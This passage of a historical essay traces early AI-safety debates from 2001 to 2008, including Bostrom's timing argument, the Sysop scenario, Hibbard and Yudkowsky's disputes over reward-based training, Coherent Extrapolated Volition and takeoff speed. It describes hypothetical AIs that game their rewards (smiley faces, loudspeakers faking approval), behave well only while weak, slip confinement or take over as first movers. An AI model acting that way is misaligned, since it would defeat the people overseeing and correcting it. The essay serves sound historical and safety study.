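Bostrom anticipated this objection. He wrote that calling a disaster endurable does not make it acceptable or minor, and he described Maxipok as a rule of thumb alongside other moral aims. This reply is reasonable as long as the aims don't compete. But when a charity must choose between feeding people and studying extinction, for example, the strict utilitarian argument always favours the future. Whether that is a mistake depends mainly on whether people who might never exist have the same claim on us as people who are hungry now.

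### Surgery instead of roulette

More than twenty years later, Bostrom returned to the question of speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He rejected Leitl's 2001 comparison of AI with Russian roulette and instead compared it with a dangerous operation for a patient who has a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, he wrote, and a superintelligence might cure ageing and disease. The paper considers only the interests of people now alive, a case for which he had given no exchange rate between delay and risk in 2003.

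His simplest calculation assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy twenty-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If launching the superintelligence kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. The calculation compares only averages, and few people would accept a 90 per cent chance of death for a 10 per cent chance of 1,400 years of life. Later versions of his model allow for such caution.

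This calculation compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allowed for waiting while research made the machine safer, the best delay depended on how fast the risk fell. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent. Under his formula, if it falls by 1 per cent of its current value each year, launching immediately is best, because waiting reduces the risk too little. If it falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay is about nine years. If it falls by 90 per cent a year, the best delay is under two years, because most of the risk is soon gone.

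The model probably overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It uses the same 2.5 per cent annual chance of dying for everyone, which is what a life expectancy of 40 years implies if the risk never changes. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 1 per cent of the world's population, because the real risk is low for most people now and rises as they age.

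Much of this follows from what he wrote in 2003, including the wish to build superintelligence both carefully and soon. In *Bostrom on AI development* (2026), the technology magazine Mindplex nevertheless called the new paper a "striking evolution" from his cautious 2014 book. The larger change from his 2002 and 2003 papers is in when he thinks safety work does most good. In 2002 he stressed foresight because nobody could learn from an existential disaster. In 2026 he assumed that researchers would make only moderate progress until they had the actual system to study, then very rapid progress for some weeks or months. He therefore suggested moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This plan works only if researchers can safely test the finished system, which would be impossible if takeoff happened within weeks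 or hours, as Yudkowsky assumed.

By 2026 Bostrom had also become more worried about enforcement. In 2002 he had defended pre-emptive strikes to stop dangerous nanotechnology, though he already listed a repressive world government among the shrieks. He now warned that enforcing a pause on AI might require a strong control apparatus and push the future towards totalitarianism. A pause might also drive the work underground or turn into a permanent ban. If hardware kept improving during the pause, progress afterwards might be explosive, as Leitl had feared in 2001. Bostrom preferred that a company with a lead over its rivals use some of it for extra precautions, since such a pause ends when the others catch up. He conceded that these leads were only a few months long at the time.

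The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, read *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI and called that position abhorrent in the circumstances. On the forum LessWrong, a critic predicted that people would quote the paper's surgery comparison and slogan to argue for speed and forget its assumptions. Bostrom answered that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, or as the view he would endorse all things considered, but thought it worth examining as one part of a more complicated ethics.

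So Bostrom's answer for future generations has not changed since 2003. In a note at the top of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he had planned to analyse the timing from their point of view too, but had left this for later work that "might never get done". The paper itself still cites *Astronomical Waste* for the result that very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

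## 2001 to 2006: what the AI should want, and who should decide

Bostrom advised giving the first superintelligence a philanthropic goal, but this left open exactly what the goal should be and who should choose it. People who agreed with Yudkowsky that human survival depended on an AI's design disagreed about both. On SL4 they argued first about what a Friendly AI might do once it had power.

### The Sysop

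"Sysop" is short for system operator, the person who runs a shared computer and decides what each user may do on it. In the Sysop scenario, a Friendly superintelligence does this job for the physical world. It controls access to matter and energy, lets people do as they like with their own share, and stops anyone from harming others or exposing them to risks they have not accepted.

On 7 December 2001 Jeff Bone, a subscriber to SL4, argued about the scenario with Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute. Bone doubted that any AI could remove involuntary risk. He recalled an actuary's estimate that people who never died of disease, old age or violence would still live only about 600 years on average, because accidents would kill them. To prevent accidents the AI would have to predict them, and Bone thought physics limited how accurately it could simulate the world. Atkins answered that preventing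 even a tenth of the bad events would be worth doing, which is enough to meet the objection.

Bone's other complaint was harder to answer. Atkins had said that a Sysop would create the most perfect universe that physical law allows, and Bone replied that nobody could define such a universe in terms everyone would accept. Greater safety usually means some loss of liberty, he wrote, as Americans were finding after the attacks of 11 September, and what counts as safe is a value judgement.

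Atkins said that the Institute wanted to build a seed mind with a low risk of being unfriendly, not a Sysop, and that the mind would decide for itself what to become. If it stayed Friendly, it would choose only what was worth the risk. Bone called this tautological, and had some reason to. If "Friendly" means making good choices, Atkins had said only that an AI that makes good choices will make good choices. Bone nevertheless supported the Institute until somebody had a better plan.

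People were still arguing about the Sysop scenario in June 2002, when Leitl objected to any ruler with absolute control. Someone on the Extropians list replied by asking whether the laws of physics were evil too, and complained that people kept confusing the Sysop with Friendly AI itself. Ames (2002) drew the same distinction, calling Friendly AI a specific design and the Sysop one speculation out of many. The distinction is sound, but the comparison with physics is not, because someone would have to choose the AI's starting values, unlike the laws of physics, which nobody chose.

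### Machines that value human happiness

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had already argued that machines should want people to be happy. He made the case in *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), a magazine column that summarised a draft book. He expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years, while Kurzweil expected them in about thirty.

To control them, he preferred reinforcement learning to rules such as Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. Rules are ambiguous, and he worried that a superintelligent machine would look for loopholes. In reinforcement learning, a machine tries various actions, receives a reward or a penalty, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. The choice of what to reward therefore defines what the machine values.

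Under Hibbard's plan, fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into a more powerful machine as its source of reward. The powerful machine would also learn to predict people's future happiness, so that it would not pursue only their immediate happiness.

Hibbard warned against having the machine maximise average happiness. Suppose nine people have a happiness of 8 and one has 2. The average is 7.4, and the machine could raise it to 8 by killing the unhappy one. He wanted the machine to act like a mother who values each child and gives her attention where it is needed. He also wanted machines to have no values that served their own interests, because people would be unable to tell how a conflict between those interests and human ones was affecting the machines'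 thoughts.

Hibbard's plan was almost the reverse of Leitl's. Leitl wanted people to move into computers before anyone built an AI, but Hibbard thought human minds in powerful machines would be dangerous because humans are selfish. He wrote that the highest recorded IQ is only about twice the average, while the largest computer might have 100,000 times the power of an average one. People who stayed in their own bodies would be at the mercy of those who had uploaded. He hoped society would let people upload only if they accepted a hard-wired love of all humans.

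Hibbard brought these ideas to SL4 in October 2002, adding that it would be suicidal to build machines that mimic human emotions. In December, someone on the list replied that a Friendly seed AI would not have positive and negative reinforcement in Hibbard's sense.

### The critique of May 2003

On 9 May 2003, Hibbard (2003) argued in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* that the Institute's approach ignored politics, left its key terms undefined, defined friendliness in a way only a superintelligence could apply, and had an insufficient theory of intelligence. Yudkowsky answered for the Institute the next day.

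Yudkowsky largely conceded Hibbard's point about terms. The guidelines told designers to have the AI distinguish "valid" from "mistaken" influences on its goals but gave no exact test for either, and Hibbard feared that a company could define the words to suit itself. Yudkowsky agreed that the theory was incomplete and that this was alarming. He wanted to restate it entirely in terms of things that physically exist, information the AI can receive through its senses, and computations it knows how to perform.

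The objection about superintelligence concerned what an AI should value while it was still learning. *Creating Friendly AI* described a mature AI that would understand most human minds well enough to distinguish what everyone shares from what varies between people, and would base its altruism on what they share. Hibbard said that until then the programmers, and so in practice their employers, would supply its values. Yudkowsky answered that a young AI should not act in the real world, and that if it had to, it should do what its programmer told it. Hibbard replied that it could hardly learn what all humans share without meeting many of them.

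Yudkowsky and Hibbard partly misunderstood each other about intelligence. Yudkowsky's theory was Bayesian, meaning that an AI should revise the probabilities of its beliefs as evidence arrives. Hibbard thought that reasoning had to grow out of sensory experience and reward. A learner that loses a game of chess has to work out which of its forty moves caused the loss, and he believed that brains evolved reasoning to solve problems of this kind. Yudkowsky thought Hibbard was proposing a non-Bayesian form of reasoning and compared it to a perpetual motion machine. Hibbard denied this. He meant that the Institute's theory of friendliness included things that any intelligent machine would have anyway, such as an understanding of how it came to exist.

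### Who would own the machines

Hibbard cared most about the political objection. *Creating Friendly AI* had dismissed regulation as probably unworkable and relied on the most advanced projects to attract the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to handle the problem well. Hibbard replied that history shows the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions.

He also doubted that the researchers would be in charge. They might have the breakthrough ideas, but the most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers, not the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. Wealthy organisations would own those computers and would give the AIs the organisations' values, which meant profit for companies and political and military power for governments. He thought the dangerous AIs would be those able to form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people. He believed that only a strong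 public movement, acting through elected governments and an agency with inspectors, could force the owners to protect everyone else.

Yudkowsky thought the danger was accident rather than selfishness. He argued that giving an AI selfish values took the same knowledge as giving it fair ones, so people who lacked that knowledge would fail at both. People who fought over the AI's values were therefore "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He accepted that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but only because they made it easier to build an AI carelessly, a point he and Leitl had already agreed on. He could not write rules that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to write the same rules themselves.

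He then listed six assumptions he thought Hibbard was making and rejected all of them. Among them were that AIs would improve gradually and at about the same rate everywhere, and that a government employee could look at a design and tell whether it was safe. Hibbard denied having said that safe AI would be easy to build or regulate. He argued that inspectors didn't find nuclear power simple either, but people still expected them to oversee it.

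Yudkowsky's argument shows that a selfish project would need the same technical knowledge as a fair one, but not that people with this knowledge would use it fairly. He doubted that anyone capable of mastering the subject would do something "so small and mean" with it, the kind of trust in individuals that Hibbard had warned against. But Hibbard's agency could not have enforced safe values unless somebody knew how to specify them.

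### A draft law

Yudkowsky had pressed Leitl for a concrete plan in 2002, and on 26 May 2003 he asked Hibbard for one specific, enforceable regulation that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity. He said no previous advocate of regulation had met this challenge. Hibbard answered three days later with a draft.

His rule covered any machine that could learn and could perform at least a set number of operations a second, perhaps 10¹⁵. That threshold was 25 times the speed of a supercomputer he gave as an example of where AI would probably first appear. Human happiness had to be the machine's only initial source of reward, and experts in human behaviour would train it to recognise happiness. Harmless programs that needed more power could apply for exemptions.

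In the strict version, only a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project could build such machines. Any chip with more than a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the threshold speed would detect when it was linked to many others to work on one problem, and would then stop working unless it had an inspection certificate. The government could also restrict sales of these chips to inspected computer centres. Police would recruit informers among AI designers, and treaties would set up international inspection like that for nuclear materials. In a looser version, private projects could get licences if they accepted inspectors into their design teams and proved to the inspectors that their designs complied.

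Hibbard admitted that surprises could defeat the plan, for example if someone produced human-level intelligence with only 10¹¹ operations a second, a ten-thousandth of his threshold. One of his own limits would have let ordinary shops sell a single chip that fast. Still, the draft was specific, as Yudkowsky had asked. Its weakest part was the requirement about happiness, which would have written one unproven theory of safe AI into law, but the controls on chips and the embedded inspectors did not depend on that theory.

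Hibbard wanted to delay the law because, as he wrote on 26 May, regulation would be counterproductive until machines showed real intelligence, which he expected to take decades. He believed the Singularity would come years or decades after that, because difficult technical problems would remain and a machine would need a lot of experience to learn good judgement. He answered the objection that rules would hold back only the law-abiding by arguing that outlaws would have to hide their computers, staff and network use, while a public project could have a budget on the scale of national defence. This is a better answer than Leitl's, provided that governments had as much time as Hibbard expected.

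The exchange ended with an argument about democracy. Yudkowsky wrote that democracy "does not confer infallibility" and that Congress could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the Institute. He later added to his critique that the Institute's contempt for the public reminded him of debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s.

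### Goertzel: build it and teach it

Ben Goertzel thought the argument about regulation was mainly about how fast AI would develop. In a post that Hibbard quoted, he wrote that inspection and peer review could help if AI arrived gradually, while the Institute's concerns were more relevant to a hard takeoff. He expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find very reassuring.

In an essay on AI morality, Goertzel (2002) wrote that the programs of the day raised no serious moral issue, because a human operated them and was to blame for any harm. He expected this to change once AIs had general intelligence and acted on their own. He proposed a hierarchy of values, with the most abstract at the top and more specific ones below. Programmers would build in the basic values that were easy enough to write down and teach the AI the others. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality*,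 identified the movement from abstract to concrete as new to their discussions.

In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) wanted an AI that valued joy and growth and respected people's choices, an ideal he called "Voluntary Joyous Growth". He expected to learn how to produce one by building and teaching early systems, because he thought a theory developed before such systems existed would probably be wrong.

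In 2006 Yudkowsky said that he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he still considered correct, although he stood by some of its criticisms of other methods. He had changed his mind through five years of theoretical work, and he still had no AI on which to test his new ideas.

Like Molloy's plan to cull unfriendly AIs, Goertzel's method could miss an AI that behaved well only while it was weak. An AI might also learn values that fit only its classroom, and its teachers would need time to notice and correct this. The method is therefore much safer in a gradual takeoff than in the semi-hard one Goertzel predicted.

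They also disagreed about how much certainty was possible. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky wanted a guarantee that would hold through a billion successive changes an AI made to itself. For a 99 per cent chance of getting through that many independent changes, the risk of failure at each could be only about one in a hundred billion. No amount of observation could establish so small a risk, so he looked for mathematical proof. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, thought that no method was likely to provide a guarantee and settled for improving the odds.

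### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the first AI should work out what humanity would want under better conditions, and act on that. He considered it harder to give an AI any lasting goal without killing everyone, and he said the paper did not explain how.

He began with a man called Fred who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him what he decided on would not really help him, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. The choice he would make with that knowledge is his "volition".

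For larger questions, an AI would model each person's mind and estimate what that person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the person they wished to be, and had matured alongside others. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve. Fred says he wants to do it because Steve is dangerous, but his real reason is that he hates Steve. He believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. The AI would conclude that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

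Yudkowsky named three things that could make such a conclusion unreliable:

- **Spread** is unpredictability. A person might have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that nobody can calculate.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction, as when someone wants a banana only until they get it.
- **Distance** is the difficulty of explaining the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now.

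"Coherence" meant strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. A weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if there were an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand, the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

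Two days after writing these rules, Yudkowsky decided that they did not necessarily belong in the first version of the program, because they might make that version too hard to replace. He intended it mainly to find out what humanity would rather have in its place, which might be a different AI, a set of laws or nothing at all. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI was supposed to shut down harmlessly.

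He mainly wanted to avoid a list of moral principles chosen by programmers. He imagined that human psychology contains 245 separate drives and that somebody copies only ten of them into an AI. The AI would disregard the other 235, and might, for example, keep people safe by taking away their liberty. A list would also freeze the morality of its time. Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by parts of the America of 2000, and he thought later generations would probably find something monstrous in our time.

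He also wanted to give people no reason to fight over the first AI. He asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who sincerely feared making a mistake. Neither side could tell the other to adopt its values. Each could only advise the other to allow for its own errors and to consult everyone's extrapolated wishes, so he followed that advice himself. This was his fullest answer to Hibbard's question about whose values the AI would have, but it works only for builders who are already cautious and fair-minded, and Hibbard was worried about builders who weren't.

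### Objections to the new proposal

Christian Rovner noticed that an extrapolated majority could still mistreat a minority. Yudkowsky had conceded in the paper that if 80 per cent of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to disenfranchise the rest, and he called this "a real possibility". He refused to add a bill of rights. He thought that if he listed ten rights he would get at least three wrong, and that imposing them would amount to taking over the world. He also would not start by giving each person a separate wish, as a libertarian might prefer. A collective AI could later hand power to individuals, but he thought a system of separate wishes could never revise its own basic rules. He said that he had once been a libertarian who ruled out even the smallest touch without consent, but was no longer sure.

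The remaining protection was a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no before the AI acted. The programmers could try at most three versions, to keep them from retrying until they got a result they liked. A veto gives the judge much less power than writing the rules would. But the judge still needs some standard for refusing, and that standard can't come from the extrapolation the judge is checking.

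Samantha Atkins asked whether a few unusually wise people might have better wishes than humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky replied that whoever defined wisdom for the AI would in effect be choosing the rulers. When Philip Sutton asked what would happen if somebody disagreed with the result, Yudkowsky said the extrapolation had no moral authority and nobody had to change their opinions to match it. He was less patient with speculation about what humanity would turn out to want, and anyone who wanted to discuss it on SL4 had to donate to the Institute, at $10 for 48 hours or $1,000 for a pass lasting until the Singularity.

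Hibbard returned to the politics of AI in 2005. In July, *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) called for a broad movement to regulate the motives of machines, because he thought machines would otherwise reverse a long trend towards social equality. In December, *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (Hibbard, 2005) argued that the Institute was unlikely to build the first AI in competition with Google, IBM, Microsoft and the American and Japanese governments, and that if it did come first, the American government would take over the project. Hibbard cited George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee whose encryption research the government had tried to suppress after he applied for a patent in 1977.

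He also doubted that humanity's extrapolated wishes would converge. If they didn't, Yudkowsky's AI would shut down, but nothing would stop another group from building one by a different method. This was his most damaging point, because a harmless shutdown would protect people only from that AI, and Yudkowsky himself believed there were many careless builders.

Some of Hibbard's other objections were weaker. He complained that the theory assumed a final state of human history, although Yudkowsky had described the first program as something for humanity to replace. He also cited Gödel's theorem against the Institute's plan to prove that an AI's goals would never change. Gödel showed that any consistent mathematical system able to express arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. That does not rule out proving a particular statement about a particular program, which mathematicians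 do regularly.

Hibbard thought that, apart from its confusions, Yudkowsky's proposal resembled his own, since both would combine everyone's wishes or feelings and give more weight to people's objections. The one large difference is that Hibbard's machine would take its reward from visible signs of happiness, while Yudkowsky's would try to work out what people would want if they understood the situation.

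### Smiling faces and tanks

Yudkowsky had been attacking the use of outward signs of happiness since the argument over the draft law. In May 2003 he told Hibbard that quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy a machine trained on faces, voices and body language. So would "euphoride", an imaginary drug that keeps people blissful. The machine would appear to work until it had the power to replace humans. Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine would learn that lasting happiness comes from things like family, freedom and meaningful work, just as a baby's liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. He added that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. The comparison with a baby assumes the inherited human nature that turns liking into love, which a machine would not have unless somebody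 built it in.

In 2004 tiny smiley faces replaced the mannequins, and in June 2006 Yudkowsky used them in a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophes. He quoted Hibbard's 2001 plan and asked whether an AI built that way would fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". He compared such an AI to a neural network that, according to a well-known story, the US Army had trained to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network did well on the army's own pictures but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, admitted that he could find no first-hand report of this and that it might not have happened. The philosopher Colin Allen, commenting on the same chapter, thought that repeating such an old story taught readers very little.

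Hibbard objected on 5 June that he had never proposed using the kind of network the army had used, and that a superintelligence would recognise faces better than people do. He also said that Yudkowsky was criticising an idea that Hibbard had replaced in 2004. In the newer design, the machine would go on learning to recognise happiness, and people would reward it when they agreed with its judgements. Yudkowsky replied that the problem affected learning from examples in general. He argued that a young AI could not fill the galaxy with smiley faces, so nobody would have occasion to teach it that they didn't count as happiness, and that once it was superintelligent, the correction would come too late.

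Two days after his first message, Hibbard asked whether Yudkowsky was describing a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness. He thought it was contradictory for a machine to be able to rule the galaxy but not tell a smiley from a human being. He set out six conditions for a fairer test. One dealt with his own earlier warning about averages by having the machine count dead people as maximally unhappy. If they scored 0, for example, killing the unhappy tenth person would lower the average from 7.4 to 7.2 instead of raising it to 8.

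Yudkowsky gave his most careful answer on 12 June. He agreed that a superintelligence could easily tell a smiley from a smile, but said this was different from sorting them into the categories the programmer had in mind. Suppose an AI learns from three smiles, labelled "plus", and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, labelled "minus". It later sees two new smiles and three smileys, along with more animals, some galaxies and some tiny factories. A rule that puts only the smiles under "plus" fits all fifteen original examples, but so does a rule that includes the smileys, and nothing in the new pictures shows which rule the programmer meant.

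A few labelled examples are consistent with a huge number of rules. There are 512 possible pictures made of nine black or white squares, and 2⁵¹² ways to sort them into two groups. Labelling fifteen of the pictures still leaves 2⁴⁹⁷ ways, a number with 150 digits. A learning program has to choose among them by some built-in preference, usually for simple rules, and "cloudy" may be a simpler rule than "contains a tank".

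This largely answers the charge of contradiction. The machine could understand exactly what people meant by a smile and still be rewarded by smileys. Hibbard nevertheless repeated the charge in his summary of the dispute, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), and accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason. Loosemore later made a similar argument in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, saying that such scenarios describe machines too incoherent to be plausible.

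Hibbard made a better argument in his last message, on 15 June. He wrote that reinforcement learning is a type of problem, not a particular algorithm, so the failure of one algorithm does not rule out the others. He added that people agree almost unanimously about what a human is, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify as they do. Yudkowsky had already suggested how this might fail too. The machine could build tiny loudspeakers that played "Yes! Good job!" and count them as agreement.

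Hibbard was right that the smiley example does not prove that every possible algorithm would have the same problem, but he did not name one that avoided it. He also defined reinforcement learning so broadly that he counted evolution as an example. Evolution rewards reproduction, yet it has produced people who understand this and use contraception, so at least one process that Hibbard called reinforcement learning has produced intelligent creatures that do not want what it rewarded.

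Yudkowsky showed that more intelligence would not by itself make a machine value what its trainers had in mind. He had called Hibbard's design "invariably fatal" in 2003, but he did not show that training by reward must end in disaster. His scenario requires the machine to become too powerful to correct before its trainers have seen it make this kind of mistake. If its abilities grew slowly enough, it would make some smiley faces while its trainers could still correct it.

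## 2005 to 2008: the objection that it was too early to work on the problem

Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed about what goals a superintelligence should have, but both thought the question worth years of work before anyone could build one. From 2005, people who had never read the mailing lists began to hear about the subject. Yudkowsky wrote that he often heard the objection that nobody needed to worry about Friendly AI yet because AI did not exist.

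### Kurzweil's book and the Stanford summit

Ray Kurzweil did the most to spread the idea of the Singularity. *Is the singularity near?*, a 2006 post on the blog Science and Reason, described him as perhaps its most visible exponent, after a series of books that began in 1990. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that machines would reach human intelligence by 2029 and that the Singularity would come in 2045. Many of his readers could expect to live to see both dates.

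Kurzweil took the danger of AI seriously but doubted that any purely technical safeguard could work, because a greater intelligence would get around anything a lesser one devised. He put more trust in open markets and gradual progress, which he hoped would lead machines to reflect the values of the society that made them. His argument, like Vinge's in 1993, applies to locks and confinement, but much less to Friendly AI, which was not supposed to want to get around its own goals.

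Kurzweil gave the keynote talk at the Singularity Summit in Stanford University's Memorial Auditorium on 13 May 2006, according to Boing Boing's *Singularity conference at Stanford on May 13* (2006). Admission was free, and *Singularity Summit at Stanford* by michaelroyames (2006) put the seating at around 1,800. Tyler Emerson of the Singularity Institute insisted in an email to Fight Aging! (*The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*) that a Stanford programme had organised the event and that the Institute was only one of three co-sponsors. However, MIRI's *Singularity Summit* names the Institute, Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, a founder of PayPal, as the conference's founders. Emerson said that Thiel had become involved partly because Yudkowsky's work impressed him.

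The danger of AI was one of many subjects at the summit. *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* includes talks by Bostrom on AI and existential risks, Yudkowsky on the human importance of the intelligence explosion, and Kurzweil on whether the takeoff would be hard or soft. Max More asked whether superintelligence would come with "superwisdom", which Yudkowsky had assumed ten years earlier. The environmental writer Bill McKibben, a critic of the technologies most of the other speakers hoped for, spoke on "Being good enough". In the press release, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, Todd Davies of Stanford said that some people were working to hasten the Singularity while others thought it unlikely, or even dangerous and undesirable.

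### Three meanings of "too early"

Someone who said it was too early to work on Friendly AI might have meant that AI was far off, that the danger was small, or that nobody could do anything useful about it yet. People often treated these claims as one, although any of them can be true without the others. If a large asteroid were going to hit the Earth in a hundred years, the collision would be far off, but the danger would be great and astronomers could usefully start tracking it immediately. A tenth-century peasant with tuberculosis, one of Yudkowsky's examples, was in immediate and serious danger but had no way to find a cure.

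Yudkowsky replied to all three claims in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He dated the draft 31 August 2006, and Oxford University Press published the book in July 2008. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that as of January 2006 he could find no major works on the subject to cite. He meant the technical literature, since he also cited Bostrom's paper on existential risk and thanked Bostrom, Hanson, Goertzel and Hibbard for their comments.

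### Whether AI was far off

The chapter's argument does not depend on when AI will arrive. Yudkowsky called the reaction "We don't need to worry about Friendly AI because we don't yet have AI" misguided or downright suicidal. He argued that people could not rely on being warned long in advance, because those who lived through past technological revolutions had seldom seen them coming.

His example was nuclear energy. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of drawing power from atoms as "moonshine". Nine years later, Enrico Fermi's team started the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction at the University of Chicago.

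The team had built a pile of uranium and graphite, adding layers slowly and steadily. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. A chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. With the 57th layer, k could exceed 1. On 2 December 1942 the physicists withdrew the last control rod a little at a time until k reached 1.0006.

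A generation of neutrons lasted about a tenth of a second on average, so there were about 1,200 generations in two minutes. Since 1.0006 to the power 1,200 is about 2, the reaction doubled every two minutes. The doubling took this long only because a few of the neutrons appear about ten seconds after the fission. If the pile had reached the same k without these delayed neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

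Yudkowsky applied this to an AI that improves itself. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, one initial improvement produces about 1,670 in all (1 ÷ 0.0006) and then the process stops. If each leads to 1.0006, the process keeps growing as long as that number holds. A tiny difference in the machine could therefore change the result enormously. He concluded that slow progress in AI research was no guide to how fast an AI would improve once it existed, just as the pace of physics research was no guide to the speed of a chain reaction.

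The comparison shows that a sudden jump is possible, but it gives no reason to expect one soon. Fermi could calculate k from theory, and he predicted that the pile would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers. Nobody could calculate such a number for AI, so nobody knew how close researchers in 2006 were to a jump. The number might also fall as the easy improvements ran out, a possibility that Good had ignored. Fission is also a convenient example. At the Stanford panel in 2000, John Holland had instead compared AI to fusion power, which five decades of expensive research had failed to deliver.

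Not knowing when AI will arrive is still a reason to start early. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI is equally likely to arrive in any of the next hundred years, and that learning to make it safe takes twenty years. People who start now have a 20 per cent chance of being too late, and each year of delay adds a percentage point, even though AI is on average fifty years away. If everyone knew that AI would arrive in exactly fifty years, they could wait thirty years without adding any risk. Anyone who accepted Bostrom's argument about the stakes would think it worth a year's work to reduce the risk by a single percentage point.

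This calculation treats twenty years of work begun now as equal to twenty years begun later. If researchers will learn much more once they have better machines to study, work done in the early years is worth less.

### Whether the danger was small

As in 2001, Yudkowsky warned that people imagine an AI as a kind of person, this time citing a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil. Their subjects firmly believed that God could be in many places and attend to many things at once. But when they retold stories about God or answered questions about them, they described him as being in one place and doing one thing at a time. Barrett and Keil gave other subjects the same stories with God replaced by Uncomp, a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. These subjects also pictured Uncomp as strongly humanlike, though less so than God.

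He also thought people underrated intelligence because the word made them think of the difference between an ordinary person and Einstein. He considered the difference between a mouse and a person a better guide. In response to the claim that intelligence is no match for a gun, he wrote that guns are themselves a product of intelligence. Humans began without impressive claws or teeth, and they defeated lions and wolves with weapons they invented.

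A powerful AI would not necessarily be hostile. Yudkowsky used the name "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy" for the mistake of inferring what an AI will do from what it could do. In his example, someone reasons that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes, without considering whether the machine would want to bake them. He applied this both to people who opposed AI because it could wipe out humanity and to people who wanted it because it could save millions of lives.

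He thought the danger was greatest if there was a "first-mover effect", meaning that the future would depend mainly on whichever mind first passed some threshold, such as the ability to keep improving itself. An unfriendly first mover could destroy humanity, and a Friendly one could prevent later AIs from doing so. He regarded *Homo sapiens* as a first mover because chimpanzees are our very close evolutionary relatives, but our species reached the important abilities slightly earlier and ended up with all the technology.

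He sorted plans for dealing with AI by how many people had to cooperate:

| Who has to cooperate | Example | When it could work |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | A permanent worldwide ban | Only if nobody ever breaks it |
| A majority | Laws that make researchers report how they keep their AIs friendly | If no single AI can cause a global catastrophe, and friendly AIs can hold off the rest |
| One capable group | Building the first Friendly AI | If that AI can protect people from later ones |

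Yudkowsky thought plans that needed everyone's cooperation were usually impossible, and plans that needed a majority's took decades and depended partly on luck. He thought raising a hundred million dollars was hard, but much easier than achieving global political change. Every plan except a perfect ban would fail if any single AI could destroy humanity and no Friendly AI could stop people from building one AI after another, because somebody would eventually build the fatal one. He considered this situation unlikely.

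He therefore prepared for a first mover. He argued that a plan assuming slow growth would fail disastrously if an AI made a sudden jump, whereas the technical work needed for a sudden jump would still help if growth was slow. This is a sensible way to choose what to study, but it does not justify all of his strategy, because if AI grows slowly, a small group that hurries to finish first may only make its rivals hurry too.

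Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2008) calls some of the chapter's claims about speed implausible. The reviewer still thought the chapter was probably the most important in the book, because few people trying to build an AI seemed to understand the possibilities it described. He added that the argument only required being first to be an important advantage, and that this depends only weakly on speed. He was right that an advantage can build up slowly, as when one company comes to dominate an industry over twenty years. But the case for urgency depends more on speed than he allowed, because a slow rise gives other people time to notice a mistake and correct it.

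### Hanson's doubt about a single project

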